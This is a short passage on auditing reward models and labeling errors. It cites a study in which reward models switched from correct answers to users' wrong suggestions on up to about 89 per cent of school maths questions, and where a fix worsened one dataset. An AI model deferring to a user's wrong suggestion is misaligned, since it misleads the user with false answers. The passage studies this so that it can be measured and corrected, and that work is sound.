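The types of question should be fairly narrow, because an average over all subjects can hide large differences. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model switched from the right answer to a user's wrong suggestion on 51.0 per cent of school maths questions, but on only 11.7 per cent of questions from another dataset, PlausibleQA. An attempted repair lowered another reward model's rate from 50.0 to 36.2 per cent on general exam questions but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent on school maths.

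Nobody can list every type of labeling error in advance. Auditors can look for new types among pairs whose labels changed between training rounds, or on which models from different families disagree, and check a random sample for errors that both searches would miss. Reviewers will still approve labels that match their own misconceptions, so some checks need experts or original sources in addition to more reviewers.
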